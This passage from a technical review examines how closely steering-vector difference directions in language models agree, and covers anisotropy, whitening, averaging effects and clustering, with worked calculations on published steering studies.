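One control is to make the same request in several ways, such as "Let's think step by step", "Show your working" and "Explain how you get there before you answer". If each wording adds its own w, at right angles to the others, vectors with the same wording still have a cosine of 0.9. Vectors with different wordings share only b, so their cosine drops to |b|²/10. A cosine of 0.4 across wordings would mean that the behaviour part has length 2 and the wording part has length 2.2. Real wordings overlap in vocabulary, so this method probably overestimates b.

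An irrelevant phrase of the same length, such as "Let's have lunch at noon", tests whether a tight cone depends on what the phrase means. If the lunch vectors form their own tight cone, then a constant phrase produces one even when it has nothing to do with reasoning. If the lunch cone also points the same way as the reasoning cone, their shared direction may reflect little more than the presence of an extra sentence before "Answer:".

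A model can register a request without acting on it, so even a direction common to all wordings might represent the request and not the reasoning. The ideal control would be identical text followed by different behaviour, but identical prompts produce identical activations, and subtracting them gives zero. A researcher could come close by putting both requests in every prompt: "If the question is marked A, think step by step. If it is marked B, answer immediately." The prompts in a pair then differ by one letter, and half of the pairs swap what the letters mean. Let w be the vector for A minus B. The constant is b + w in one half of the pairs and b − w in the other. Within each half the cosine is 0.9, as before. Between the halves it is

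(|b|² − |w|²)/10

which is 0.9 if the constant is all behaviour, −0.9 if it is all letter, and 0 if the two are equal. The researcher would also have to confirm that the model obeyed the rule, since Llama 3 tends to write out its working on maths problems without being asked.

Something other than the phrase or the behaviour may cause some of the agreement between difference vectors. Difference vectors for unrelated behaviours, such as answering in French or declining a request, give a baseline if the prompts follow the same template. Ethayarajh (*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, 2019) used this kind of baseline for words, subtracting the average cosine between random words from the average cosine between uses of the same word. If random words average 0, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "dog" suggests that context hardly changes the word's vector, but if they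 average 0.99, the same cosine suggests that context changes it a lot.

Comparison with random vectors is an easier test to pass. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), a direction for using analogies raised an overall score from about 3.22 to 3.94 in Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged. The effect therefore doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size, but a vector for the words "use an analogy" would probably beat a random vector too. The researchers also suspected that the direction might merely simplify the text, so they applied it to creative-writing prompts that didn't call for analogies. The outputs grew from 49 to 57 tokens, stayed fluent and contained more analogies, which simplification alone wouldn't explain.

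### Seven kinds of prompt for the same behaviours

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt using the chat version of Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions on 36 behaviours. One question tests whether the model prefers immediate rewards by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. Each prompt type used a different combination of one or more of three ingredients: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behaviour, and five example questions with answers. When the answer was filled in, they read the activation at the answer letter. Otherwise they read it at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

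For each behaviour they computed one steering vector per prompt type, from 250 pairs. The vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions:

| Prompt types compared | Cosine between steering vectors | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 | 31° to 86° |
| The four with a filled-in answer | 0.25 to 0.86 | 31° to 76° |
| Filled-in answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 | 31° to 52° |
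| The three without a filled-in answer | 0.32 to 0.44 | 64° to 71° |

Sampling noise can't explain these angles, because two vectors of the same type computed from 200 or more pairs have a cosine above 0.99. The lowest cosines make sense, since choosing an answer letter and continuing after one are different computations. But the angles in the bottom row are still more than 60 degrees, even though the reading position is the same. Under the additive model above, two such prompt types would share only about a third to two fifths of each vector's squared length.

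Even so, the seven types of vector steered about equally well. Braun and colleagues measured how far each one shifted the model's scores towards the answer that matched the behaviour, on 500 test questions per behaviour. Every type had a positive effect on average, but shifted the scores the wrong way on between 29 and 43 per cent of questions. The effect depended much more on the behaviour than on the prompt. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15 logits (the raw scores that become probabilities), and the scores shifted the wrong way on 9.5 to 22.5 per cent of questions. For the six hardest, they shifted the wrong way on about half of the questions.

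The vectors from different prompt types worked equally well only on average. The correlation between prompt types across behaviours was above 0.8 in many cases, but across individual questions it varied much more, and the vector from example questions alone correlated negatively with many of the others. The test questions also used a fixed format close to that of the filled-in prompts, which may have favoured vectors from those prompts.

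The number of pairs needed for a stable vector is the most telling result for the narrow cone. With only a filled-in answer, Braun needed about 150 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for most behaviours. Reaching 0.95 with ten pairs requires an average cosine of about 0.5 between individual difference vectors, if they are of similar length. Repeating one instruction in every pair therefore made the differences agree much more closely, but it did not improve steering. Kayan and Zhang's pairs also have a request in the prompt and no filled-in answer, so some of their agreement probably has the same cause. Their cluster centres are 8 to 22 degrees apart, closer than the vectors from any two of Braun's prompt types for a single behaviour. The models and tasks differ, but this suggests that a new way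 of eliciting the behaviour could move the cone's axis by more than the cone's width.

### Anisotropy and its causes

Ethayarajh needed a baseline because even unrelated words have activations that point in similar directions. In the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the activations of random words was well above 0 in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last of the 12 layers. Ethayarajh also described this as a narrow cone, but that cone contains the activations for all words, whereas Kayan and Zhang's contains averaged differences for one behaviour.

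Researchers disagree about the cause. An early explanation was that training keeps pushing the vectors for rare words in the same direction and that all the other vectors drift with them. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) tested this on models that build their representations from characters or bytes, which should be much less affected by rare words. Every one was markedly anisotropic in at least one layer. The speech models were markedly anisotropic in every layer, and some vision transformers were anisotropic too. Even an untrained transformer block made its inputs slightly more alike. Godey and colleagues connect this with sharp attention, where a model concentrates on a few tokens, because adding a common vector to a block's inputs sharpened its attention. But two of their vision transformers had little or no anisotropy,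 which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is inherent to self-attention.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) attribute anisotropy more to training. If the vectors near a frequent word lie close to a curved surface and vary only by a small distance t, their movement along the surface is of order t, while the bend away from it is only of order t². The update to a layer's weights depends on the activations passing through it, so training mostly reinforces directions along the surface. Later activations use those directions more, which strengthens them further. In ten models, gradients early in training were often at least ten times as strong per dimension in the directions where activations varied most as in comparison directions, though the effect was weaker late in training. Bernas and colleagues didn't alter the gradients to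 see whether anisotropy would change, so their causal claim is an inference. Their account is also compatible with attention starting an imbalance that training then amplifies.

Anisotropy varies greatly between models, so a baseline from one model can't be used for another. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent large models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as in the next highest. Removing anisotropy doesn't reliably improve a model. Ding, Martinkus and colleagues tried three methods in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) and found no consistent gains, and the most aggressive method made translations clearly worse. Centring and whitening are useful here for checking a measurement, not for improving the model.

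### What subtraction removes and what it leaves

If every activation contains the same large vector m, subtracting one activation from another cancels m. The cosines near 1 between GPT-2's activations are therefore very weak evidence about the angles between its difference vectors. A few dimensions that vary a lot between inputs are harder to remove.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five of a model's 768 dimensions often dominate cosine similarity. In two layers of the language model XLNet, a single dimension supplied more than 99 per cent of the average cosine between random words. They distinguish dimensions with a large but constant value, which push all cosines towards 1 and leave their ranking to the other dimensions, from dimensions with a large variance, which determine which pairs look similar. Removing one dimension from layer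 11 of BERT produced cosines that explained under 5 per cent of the variation in the original ones.

Subtracting paired activations cancels a coordinate's constant value but not its variance. Suppose one coordinate rises by 10 in every pair, while the other 4,095 change at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference vectors then have a cosine of about 0.71 with each other, an angle of 45 degrees, but a cosine near 0 if that coordinate is removed. If the coordinate rises in half of the pairs and falls in the rest, it alone produces two opposite clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel found that such dimensions correlate strongly with a token's absolute position and with punctuation. An inserted sentence moves the last token by the same number of places in every pair, so position could cause a constant change like this. Llama models encode relative positions, which may weaken the effect.

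The check they recommend is standardisation, which subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation. For difference vectors only the division matters, because the means cancel. If the large coordinate normally has a standard deviation of 10 and the others 0.1, the cosine in the example falls from 0.71 to about 0.0002. Whitening goes further and handles large variances along any direction, not just along single coordinates:

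d̃ᵢ = Σ^(−1/2) dᵢ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of activations at the same layer and token position, which measures how each pair of dimensions varies together. It should be computed from ordinary prompts, because a Σ computed from the difference vectors could shrink the direction under study.

Whitening also needs a lot of data. Estimating an invertible Σ in 4,096 dimensions takes more than 4,096 activations, or an adjustment that keeps the smallest variances above zero. With only 1,000 activations in that many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are random. This may explain why Braun's linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the difference of means by the inverse covariance, completely separated 500 activations on each side even for behaviours that were hard to steer.

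Centring both activations in a pair on one common mean doesn't change their difference, because the mean cancels. Subtracting the mean of the "with" prompts from one side and the mean of the "without" prompts from the other removes the average difference vector, which is the shared axis itself. The cone then disappears whether it came from wording or from behaviour. What remains can show how questions differ from one another, but it can't test the axis. Testing the axis requires subtracting the average difference vector for an irrelevant phrase instead. If the reasoning vectors still agree afterwards, the effect of adding just any sentence doesn't explain the agreement, although the particular words of the request still could.

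If a cone survives whitening, it doesn't depend on a few high-variance dimensions. If it vanishes, the result is harder to interpret, because whitening also magnifies noise in directions where activations barely vary, and angles depend on the choice of coordinates anyway. Removing dimensions and measuring the effect can help. Timkey and van Schijndel set dimensions to zero one at a time and found that those dominating the cosines were mostly not the ones that mattered most to the model's predictions. One could test a steering vector in the same way by deleting its few largest coordinates, restoring its length, and checking whether it still changes the behaviour.

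## Measuring how closely the directions agree

A set of 500 difference vectors for one behaviour has 124,750 pairs, each with its own angle. Papers usually report an average, but the same vectors can look nearly parallel or nearly perpendicular depending on what the researchers average.

### Pairwise cosines and cosines to the mean

To compare directions alone, shrink every difference vector to length 1 and call the results u₁ to u_N. The average pairwise cosine, A, is the average of uᵢ·uⱼ over all pairs of different vectors. The other common approach compares each vector with the mean of them all:

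ū = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

The length of this mean, R, measures how closely the directions agree. It is 1 if all the directions are identical and 0 if they cancel completely. R also equals the average cosine between the individual vectors and ū, because the average of uᵢ·ū is ū·ū = R², and dividing by the length of ū gives R.

Multiplying out ū·ū connects R with A. The product contains N terms of the form uᵢ·uᵢ, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) terms from pairs of different vectors, which average A. Dividing by N² gives

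R² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)·A

With hundreds of vectors, the average pairwise cosine A is therefore close to R², the square of the average cosine to the mean. The same vectors can have an average cosine to the mean of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, which corresponds to about 76 degrees.

With few vectors, R overstates agreement, because each vector is part of the mean. Five vectors at right angles to one another have an R of 0.45, even though no two agree. With 250 such vectors, R falls to 0.06. Comparing each vector with the mean of the others removes the problem.

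Neither A nor R depends on the lengths of the difference vectors. Steering usually adds the mean of the original vectors, in which longer vectors count for more. A few very long vectors can therefore pull that mean away from the direction most of the others share without changing A or R.

An average can also hide separate groups. If half of the vectors point exactly along one direction and half along another at right angles to it, every vector is 45 degrees from the mean and A is about 0.5. Both values are about the same for a single group in which each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 1 in thousands of dimensions. Even a complete list of the cosines to the mean looks the same in both cases. A histogram of the pairwise cosines distinguishes them, since the two groups produce peaks at 0 and 1, while the single group produces one peak at 0.5.

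### Why averages agree better than individual vectors

Suppose each difference vector has a shared part and a part specific to its question:

dᵢ = m + eᵢ

The shared part m has length 1. The specific parts are independent, average zero, and have a mean squared length of s². If they spread over thousands of dimensions, each is nearly at right angles to m and to the others, so dᵢ·dⱼ is about 1 and |dᵢ|² is about 1 + s². The cosine between two individual vectors is then about

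1/(1 + s²)

Averaging n vectors doesn't change m, but it reduces the mean squared length of the specific part to s²/n. Two averages of n vectors each, with no vectors in common, have a cosine of about

1/(1 + s²/n)

In the table, as in the earlier example of averaging over tokens, the specific part is three times as long as the shared part (s² = 9).

| Vectors in each average | Length of the average | Angle from the shared direction | Angle between two averages |
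|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 72° | 84° |
| 10 | 1.38 | 43° | 58° |
| 100 | 1.04 | 17° | 23° |
| 830 | 1.01 | 6° | 8.4° |

So if we divided 7,470 of these vectors at random into nine groups of 830, the averages of the groups would lie only 8.4 degrees apart. The averages would form a narrow cone even though the individual vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and the grouping is random.

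Kayan and Zhang's GSM8K clusters were about this size, and they reported angles of 8 to 22 degrees between cluster centres. For random groups of 830, an angle of 22 degrees would correspond to individual vectors 89 degrees apart. But k-means separates the vectors into groups whose centres are far apart, which widens the angles between centres, so the individual vectors are probably less than 89 degrees apart. The reported angles are compatible with individual vectors anywhere from about as close together as the centres to nearly perpendicular.

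The lengths of the individual vectors would largely show how closely their directions agree. The cluster centres had an average length of 4.51. If the individual vectors are also about 4.5 long, those in the same cluster are nearly parallel, because little cancelled when they were averaged. If they are about 14 long, those in the same cluster are typically 84 degrees apart. Kayan and Zhang already had to compute these vectors, so measuring their lengths would take almost no extra work.

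### Agreement across 36 behaviours

For each of their 36 behaviours, Braun and colleagues calculated the cosine between the mean and each of the 250 individual difference vectors from prompts with filled-in answers. The six behaviours that were easiest to steer had the highest cosines. For the six hardest, the vectors scattered widely, and some were at right angles to the mean.

Braun also divided the length of each vector by the length of the mean vector. The lengths varied little within a behaviour, so the average cosine to the mean is roughly 1 divided by this ratio, and the average pairwise cosine is roughly the square of that cosine.

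| | Easiest to steer | Hardest to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual length divided by length of the mean | about 2 | above 4 |
| Average cosine to the mean | about 0.5 (60°) | below 0.25 (over 75°) |
| Average pairwise cosine | about 0.25 (76°) | about 0.06 or less (over 86°) |

Even for the behaviours that steered best, then, the individual vectors came nowhere near forming a narrow cone.

Some of the scatter may come from the answer letters, which can split the differences into two opposed groups. Suppose every difference vector has a shared part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a letter part of length 1.73 that points one way for A and the opposite way for B, and that nothing else varies. Every vector then has length 2 and lies 60 degrees from the mean, as in the left-hand column. But two vectors with the same letter are identical, and two with different letters are 120 degrees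 apart. Braun found that the lengths had a single peak for every behaviour and concluded that complicated distributions with several peaks weren't the cause of unreliable steering. The lengths can't rule this out, because vectors of the same length can still form two groups, as they do in the example. The pairwise cosines for each behaviour would show whether the differences split this way.

Braun compared the means of random subsets with the mean of all 500 pairs. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 usually took 150 pairs, but it took fewer for behaviours that were easier to steer. The averaging formula predicts that fewer pairs are needed when the vectors agree more closely.

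These cosines are somewhat flattering, because each subset is part of the reference it is compared with. With all 500 pairs, the cosine would be exactly 1 for any data whatsoever. Allowing for the overlap, the expected cosine is

√[(1 + s²/500) / (1 + s²/n)]

For a behaviour that only just reached 0.95 with 150 pairs, this gives an s² of about 24. Its individual vectors would be 88 degrees apart, and the means of two separate samples of 150 would be 31 degrees apart. So the mean over 150 pairs can look stable by this test even when the individual vectors hardly agree.

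### Agreement and steering success

In tests by Braun and colleagues, steering shifted the model's scores the wrong way on 3 to 50 per cent of questions, depending on the behaviour. Behaviours whose directions agreed more closely tended to have larger average shifts and fewer questions on which the score moved the wrong way. Both rank correlations were statistically significant.

The link between agreement and larger shifts is partly a result of the method. Individual vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes their mean shorter. Braun added the mean at its original length, so behaviours with low agreement received a weaker push. If the individual vectors have equal lengths, raising the ratio from 2 to 4 halves the push. The link between agreement and how many questions shift the wrong way is better evidence, since a weaker push should make shifts smaller without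 reversing them.

Agreement also predicts how well steering works in newer models. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured how steeply the model's preference for the answer matching the behaviour rose with the steering strength. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, the correlation between this slope and the average cosine to the mean was between 0.63 and 0.82, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.65 after they removed differences between datasets, so agreement helps to pick out the layers where steering works best. It was 0.68 after they removed differences between layers, so agreement also helps to pick out the behaviours that are easy to steer.

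They also tested a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the difference-of-means vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. SNR's correlations with steering were between 0.69 and 0.82. Bhattarai and Alhanai call it the best predictor, but agreement was very close. SNR had the higher ordinary correlation in five of the six models, while agreement had the higher rank correlation in all six.

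SNR doesn't depend on how the activations are paired. If the pairs were shuffled, the differences would still average μ, and the squared length of their noise would be V₊ + V₋. Dividing that by the squared length of μ gives s² = 1/SNR, so SNR measures how well the difference vectors would agree after shuffling. It predicts steering about as well as the agreement between difference vectors from the real pairs does. Careful pairing matters for studying the cone, but it seems to add little when predicting whether steering with μ will work.

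To find out why these statistics work, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations with a known true direction and random noise. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the cosine between the estimated mean and the true direction. This nearly follows from the averaging formula. With n vectors, the mean's cosine with m is 1/√(1 + s²/n), so less noise improves both agreement and the accuracy of the mean. The artificial noise varied between examples, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a constant phrase, which raises agreement while pulling the mean away from the behaviour. High agreement therefore shows that the mean is a good estimate of whatever the pairs have in common, which may include more than the behaviour.

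Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report a result that seems to conflict with all this. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impersonations of Marie Curie, and used GPT-4.1 to score how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The separation between positive and negative examples had essentially no correlation with these scores (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). They describe separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in behaviour scores, so it isn't clear which one they tested. But neither measures how closely the directions agree. The distance between two means can be large because the individual vectors point the same way or because they are long, and only comparing that distance with the spread can distinguish the two cases.

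When Bas and Novak used more examples, the separation shrank but steering improved, which supports the same point. If separation means the length of the average difference, the averaging formula predicts this. In the table above, going from 10 vectors to 100 shortens the average from 1.38 to 1.04 and reduces its angle to the shared direction from 43 to 17 degrees. The shorter vector may also be one reason why higher steering strengths could be used with larger datasets, since the same setting then gives a smaller push.

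A direction can also be consistent without influencing the model's answer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the correct next word ranked first. Across 24 simple two-way concepts, a concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its strongest steering effect in each of five models. At the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small trained network could recover many answers that the output step could not, but steering had no effect there and worked only near the end of the model. Difference vectors could therefore agree closely at such a middle layer and still average to a useless steering vector. But these tests involved only one-word answers, and Billa found that steering at the middle layer worked well for refusal.

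### Disagreement between prompts and between questions

The average cosine might be low because the prompts are worded inconsistently, or because the behaviour involves a different direction for each question. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed their data to separate these explanations in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* ("rank-1" steering means steering with a single vector). They chose 20 concepts, such as sycophancy, humour and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and had GPT-5 write five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions for each. Combining every pair of instructions with every question gave 500 difference vectors per concept at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

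Their measure of alignment is the average pairwise cosine, A, at the last token of the prompt. They split it into γ, the average for vectors that share a question, and λ, the average for vectors from different questions. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs share a question, so

A = 0.008γ + 0.992λ

Robertson and colleagues call the ratio γ/A granularity and report its average over all layers. A granularity well above 1 means that the five pairs of instructions give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes between questions.

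A ratio can't show how tight the cone is. If γ and A are both 0.9, granularity is 1, and if both are 0.1 it is also 1. Differences between the instructions affect it too. Suppose the shared part of each vector has squared length 1, the part due to the instructions has squared length P, and the part due to the question has squared length Q. Vectors that share a question always come from different instructions, while a fifth of the vectors from different questions come from the same instructions. Granularity is then approximately

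(1 + Q) / (1 + 0.2P)

Granularity therefore rises when the vectors vary more with the question and falls when they vary more with the instruction, which is why many of the reported values are below 1. The lowest is 0.73, for hallucination in Gemma 3 27B. Even if the questions had no effect, P would have to be about 1.9 to give that value, which means the instructions contributed more to each vector than the shared direction did. Low granularity therefore does not show that a direction is stable. The highest value is 1.30, for frequent use of numbers in Gemma 2 2B, so vectors that shared a question were at most about 30 per cent more similar than average.

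Robertson and colleagues also divided the variation in direction into three parts. On average, differences between questions accounted for 42 per cent, differences between instructions for 16 per cent, and the interaction for another 42 per cent. The interaction is the variation specific to one combination of instructions and question. They conclude that 42 per cent of the variation reflects real differences in how a concept appears in different contexts.

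The questions' share is probably too high, because each question's average comes from only five vectors and so retains a lot of noise, whereas each average for a pair of instructions comes from 100. If the directions varied completely at random, the same calculation would give about 20 per cent for questions, 1 per cent for instructions and 79 per cent for the interaction. Applying the standard correction to the published averages gives roughly 30, 19 and 51 per cent. Questions still account for more of the variation than instructions, but about 1.6 times as much instead of 2.6. The calculation also used activations averaged over the model's response, so it doesn't break down the same alignment that granularity measures. The percentages are shares of the variation around the mean, and that variation could be large or small. If A were 0.9, the question part would be only about 4 per cent of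 each vector's squared length.

Concepts with a large question effect in one model tended to have a large one in the others, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.87, which is some evidence that the variation between questions is real. Humour and sycophancy varied a lot between questions in all three models, while hallucination and moralising varied little. If all three models received the same questions, though, some of this consistency could come from the questions GPT-5 wrote for each concept.

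The directions in which questions differ didn't produce the behaviour on their own. For each of eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, Robertson and colleagues steered with the direction along which the averages for different questions varied most. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the ordinary steering vector, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.12. The steering score fell by 18.8 points out of 100, and the answers became more coherent but didn't show the concept. This suggests that most of the steering effect comes from the shared part. The experiment doesn't show whether adding the right question-specific part to the shared part would help.

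### Removing the disagreement

Steering scores in this study are the average of two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how strongly an answer shows the concept and one for how coherent it is. Robertson and colleagues searched over layers and steering strengths for the highest score. Across 60 combinations of model and concept, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score, so it accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation. They call this an ordinary correlation in the abstract and a rank correlation in the main text. Their tables of best results imply rank correlations of about −0.38 in Gemma 3 27B, −0.45 in Llama 3.3 70B and −0.51 in Gemma 2 2B, so differences between the models don't fully explain the pattern. Each of these three figures is uncertain because it is based on only 20 concepts.

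The scoring also complicates the comparison, because some concepts may score badly even when the model expresses them successfully. Apathy had low granularity in Gemma 3 27B but the worst steering score of all, 74.2. Instructing the model to be apathetic gave an even lower average score, 63.7, mainly because the judge rated apathetic answers as incoherent.

If inconsistent instructions cause some of the disagreement, leaving out those that differ from the rest should reduce it. Robertson and colleagues averaged the vectors for each pair of instructions over the 100 questions, then kept the largest set of pairs whose averages all had cosines above 0.7 with one another. They call this clustering, although it discards the minority instead of giving each group its own steering vector. The threshold is less strict than it sounds, because averaging raises the cosines. With an s² of 9, individual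 vectors have a cosine of 0.1, but averages of 100 would have a cosine of about 0.92. A pair of instructions that falls short of 0.7 therefore probably does point in a different direction.

A short pilot test selected clustering in only 6 of the 60 cases, and the gains from it were small. The largest was 3.2 points, for hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, where two of the five pairs of instructions disagreed with the rest at nearly every layer. The other five gains were between 0 and 1.6 points. In Gemma 3 27B, a different two pairs disagreed for the same concept, and leaving them out lowered the score by 1.3 points in matched tests. The tables of best results list a clustered vector as the winner in 15 of the 60 cases, but when several methods perform almost equally well, chance often decides which comes first.

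Correcting for length helped more, at least in Gemma 3 27B, where scaling all the difference vectors to length 1 before averaging improved steering for 12 of the 20 concepts. The largest gain was 6.5 points, for the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few vectors were about ten times as long as the others and dominated the ordinary mean. The other two models had fewer such outliers, and the correction wasn't generally useful there.

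### A useful direction can be hard to find

Braun and colleagues concluded that steering is unreliable when no coherent direction represents the behaviour. Robertson and colleagues argue that a good single direction often exists but takes a lot of searching, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. Results from a study that fixes both in advance, as Braun's did, can't show whether a behaviour has no useful direction or needs a different layer.

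When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest alignment, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5 per cent of the best score found. The restriction changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average, but clearly lowered it in 8 of the 60 cases, by up to 10.8 points. These losses occurred mostly when alignment at the end of the prompt and alignment during the response peaked at different layers. In 21 cases, the two were nearly unrelated across layers. A narrow cone at the last token of the prompt therefore may not persist once the model starts to answer.

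The argument is strongest for Gemma 3 27B, where the best single vector scored higher than the average instruction for 10 of the 20 concepts and was never more than about six points behind. The evidence from the other two models is mixed. Coherent answers that don't express the concept would score close to 50, so the best scores for evil, 55.3 in Gemma 2 2B and 59.9 in Llama 3.3 70B, are not much better than no steering. The best score was below 65 in seven of the 60 cases. The search also chose its settings using the same questions that produced the final scores, which slightly inflates those scores. With more searching, many concepts that would look unsteerable at a fixed layer can be steered, but some remain hard to steer with one vector.

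Success with one vector also doesn't imply that the individual directions agree. With an s² of 9, the mean of 500 difference vectors lies less than 8 degrees from the shared direction, while any two of the vectors are typically 84 degrees apart. The mean could still steer well if the shared part changes the behaviour and the rest doesn't affect it. This doesn't require a narrow cone of individual directions, though a narrow cone would make the steering vector easier to estimate.

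## Clustering the differences and testing whether the clusters are real

Difference vectors that scatter around their mean may form a single cloud or several separate groups. A clustering algorithm returns clusters in either case, so telling the two apart takes further tests. The answer can depend on whether the algorithm compares the vectors' directions, their lengths or both.

### What each algorithm compares

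k-means looks for the k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from the vectors to their nearest centre. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, describes this as a way to compress data: k representatives stand in for all the vectors with as little squared error as possible. That can be useful even when there are no groups.

The distance between two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) point the same way but lie 2 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and lie only 1.4 apart. K-means on raw difference vectors, which Kayan and Zhang used, may therefore separate questions on which the request had a strong effect from questions on which it had a weak one. Even if the distribution of lengths has a single peak, as it did in Braun's data, k-means can split the vectors into a long group and a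 short group.

Spherical k-means clusters vectors by direction and ignores their length. It scales every vector to length 1 and picks k starting directions, then assigns each vector to the direction with the highest cosine similarity. It adds up the vectors in each cluster, scales each sum to length 1 to get the new directions, and repeats from the assignment step. This suits questions about a cone, which are about angles. But a very short difference vector counts as much as a long one, even though its direction may be mostly noise.

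A von Mises-Fisher mixture is the probabilistic version. It treats each group as a round patch on the sphere, with density proportional to

exp(κ μ·v)

at the unit vector v, where μ is the group's central direction and κ measures how tightly the group gathers around it. If κ is 0, every direction is equally likely. The fitted model can give each group its own size and κ, and it gives each vector a probability of belonging to each group. It therefore suits groups that overlap or differ in tightness. Spherical k-means is the special case with equal sizes, one common κ and all-or-nothing membership.

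Neither spherical k-means nor the mixture is clearly better on the small data sets used in *Synchronization-Based Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere* (Kapić, Crnkić and Mauša, 2026). The paper scores clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings match exactly and about 0 when they agree only by chance. On measurements of 150 irises from three species, spherical k-means scored 0.904 and the mixture 0.868. On the household spending of 40 people, spherical k-means scored 0.408 and the mixture 0.409. Both methods' results varied with the random seed, even on the iris data, which has only four measurements per flower.

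k-medoids uses one of the actual vectors as each centre, choosing the one with the smallest total distance to the rest of its cluster. It works with any measure of distance, including angles, and outliers affect it less because it doesn't square the distances. Each centre also belongs to a question that a researcher can read. For a cone, the main advantage is that the centres are individual vectors, so averaging can't make them look closer together.

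Principal component analysis before clustering removes much of the noise. Suppose there are two real groups with centres 1 apart, and each vector has noise of length 3 spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Two vectors from the same group are typically 4.24 apart, and two from different groups 4.36. Along the line joining the centres, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.047, so the centres are 21 standard deviations apart. With several thousand vectors, the first principal component would lie very close to that line and separate the groups almost perfectly. But in real data, the components with the most variance may reflect something irrelevant, such as question length, and the analysis may discard the direction that separates the groups.

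*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a typical procedure, applied to activations for sentences in agents' reasoning. The procedure projects 25,000 activations onto 100 principal components, which retain 78 per cent of the variance, then scales the results to length 1 and runs k-means with 12 clusters. The order matters because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean, so scaling afterwards preserves each vector's direction from the mean instead of from zero.

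### Subtracting the shared mean

Subtracting the mean from the difference vectors doesn't affect ordinary k-means, because shifting every vector by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. It does affect spherical k-means, which compares only the vectors' directions. In a narrow cone those directions are all nearly the same, so subtracting the mean first makes the algorithm compare how each vector deviates from the mean, which is more relevant if the aim is to find different kinds of reasoning.

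After the mean is subtracted, the angles between cluster centres don't indicate how wide the original cone was. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so they can't all point the same way. For example, nine evenly spaced clusters of equal size will have centres 97 degrees apart after subtraction, whether they were 8 or 22 degrees apart before. A paper that reports wide angles between clusters should therefore state whether the mean was subtracted first.

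Weighting the original k-means centres by cluster size gives back the overall mean, as with Kayan and Zhang's prototypes. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves a related result for a steering method that clusters the activations with and without a concept separately, then pairs up the clusters. If each cluster is weighted by its size, the shifts between paired clusters average to the difference-of-means vector, however the method pairs them. This would be true even of random clusters, so finding the difference-of-means vector at the centre of a set of clusters is no evidence that the clusters are real.

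### Two clusters from a single cloud

Suppose the difference vectors have a mean of length 1 and vary only along one direction at right angles to it, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Vectors are most common at the mean and become steadily rarer on both sides, so there are no gaps or separate groups.

k-means with two clusters cuts this cloud at the mean. Each centre is then the average of half a bell curve, which lies

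0.2 × √(2/π) = 0.16

from the middle. The centres are (1, 0.16) and (1, −0.16), and the angle between them is 2 × arctan(0.16), or about 18 degrees. With three clusters, neighbouring centres would be about 14 degrees apart. With two, any standard deviation between 0.09 and 0.24 gives an angle between 8 and 22 degrees, the range that Kayan and Zhang reported. Angles of this size are therefore no evidence of separate groups. Smaller bell-shaped variation in other directions wouldn't change this, because the best cut would still be across the direction with the most variation.

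These clusters could look convincing. If position along the bell curve reflected problem difficulty, one half would contain mostly hard problems and the other mostly easy ones. Someone might reasonably label them "complex" and "basic", and both labels would be accurate, although the boundary between the clusters would be arbitrary.

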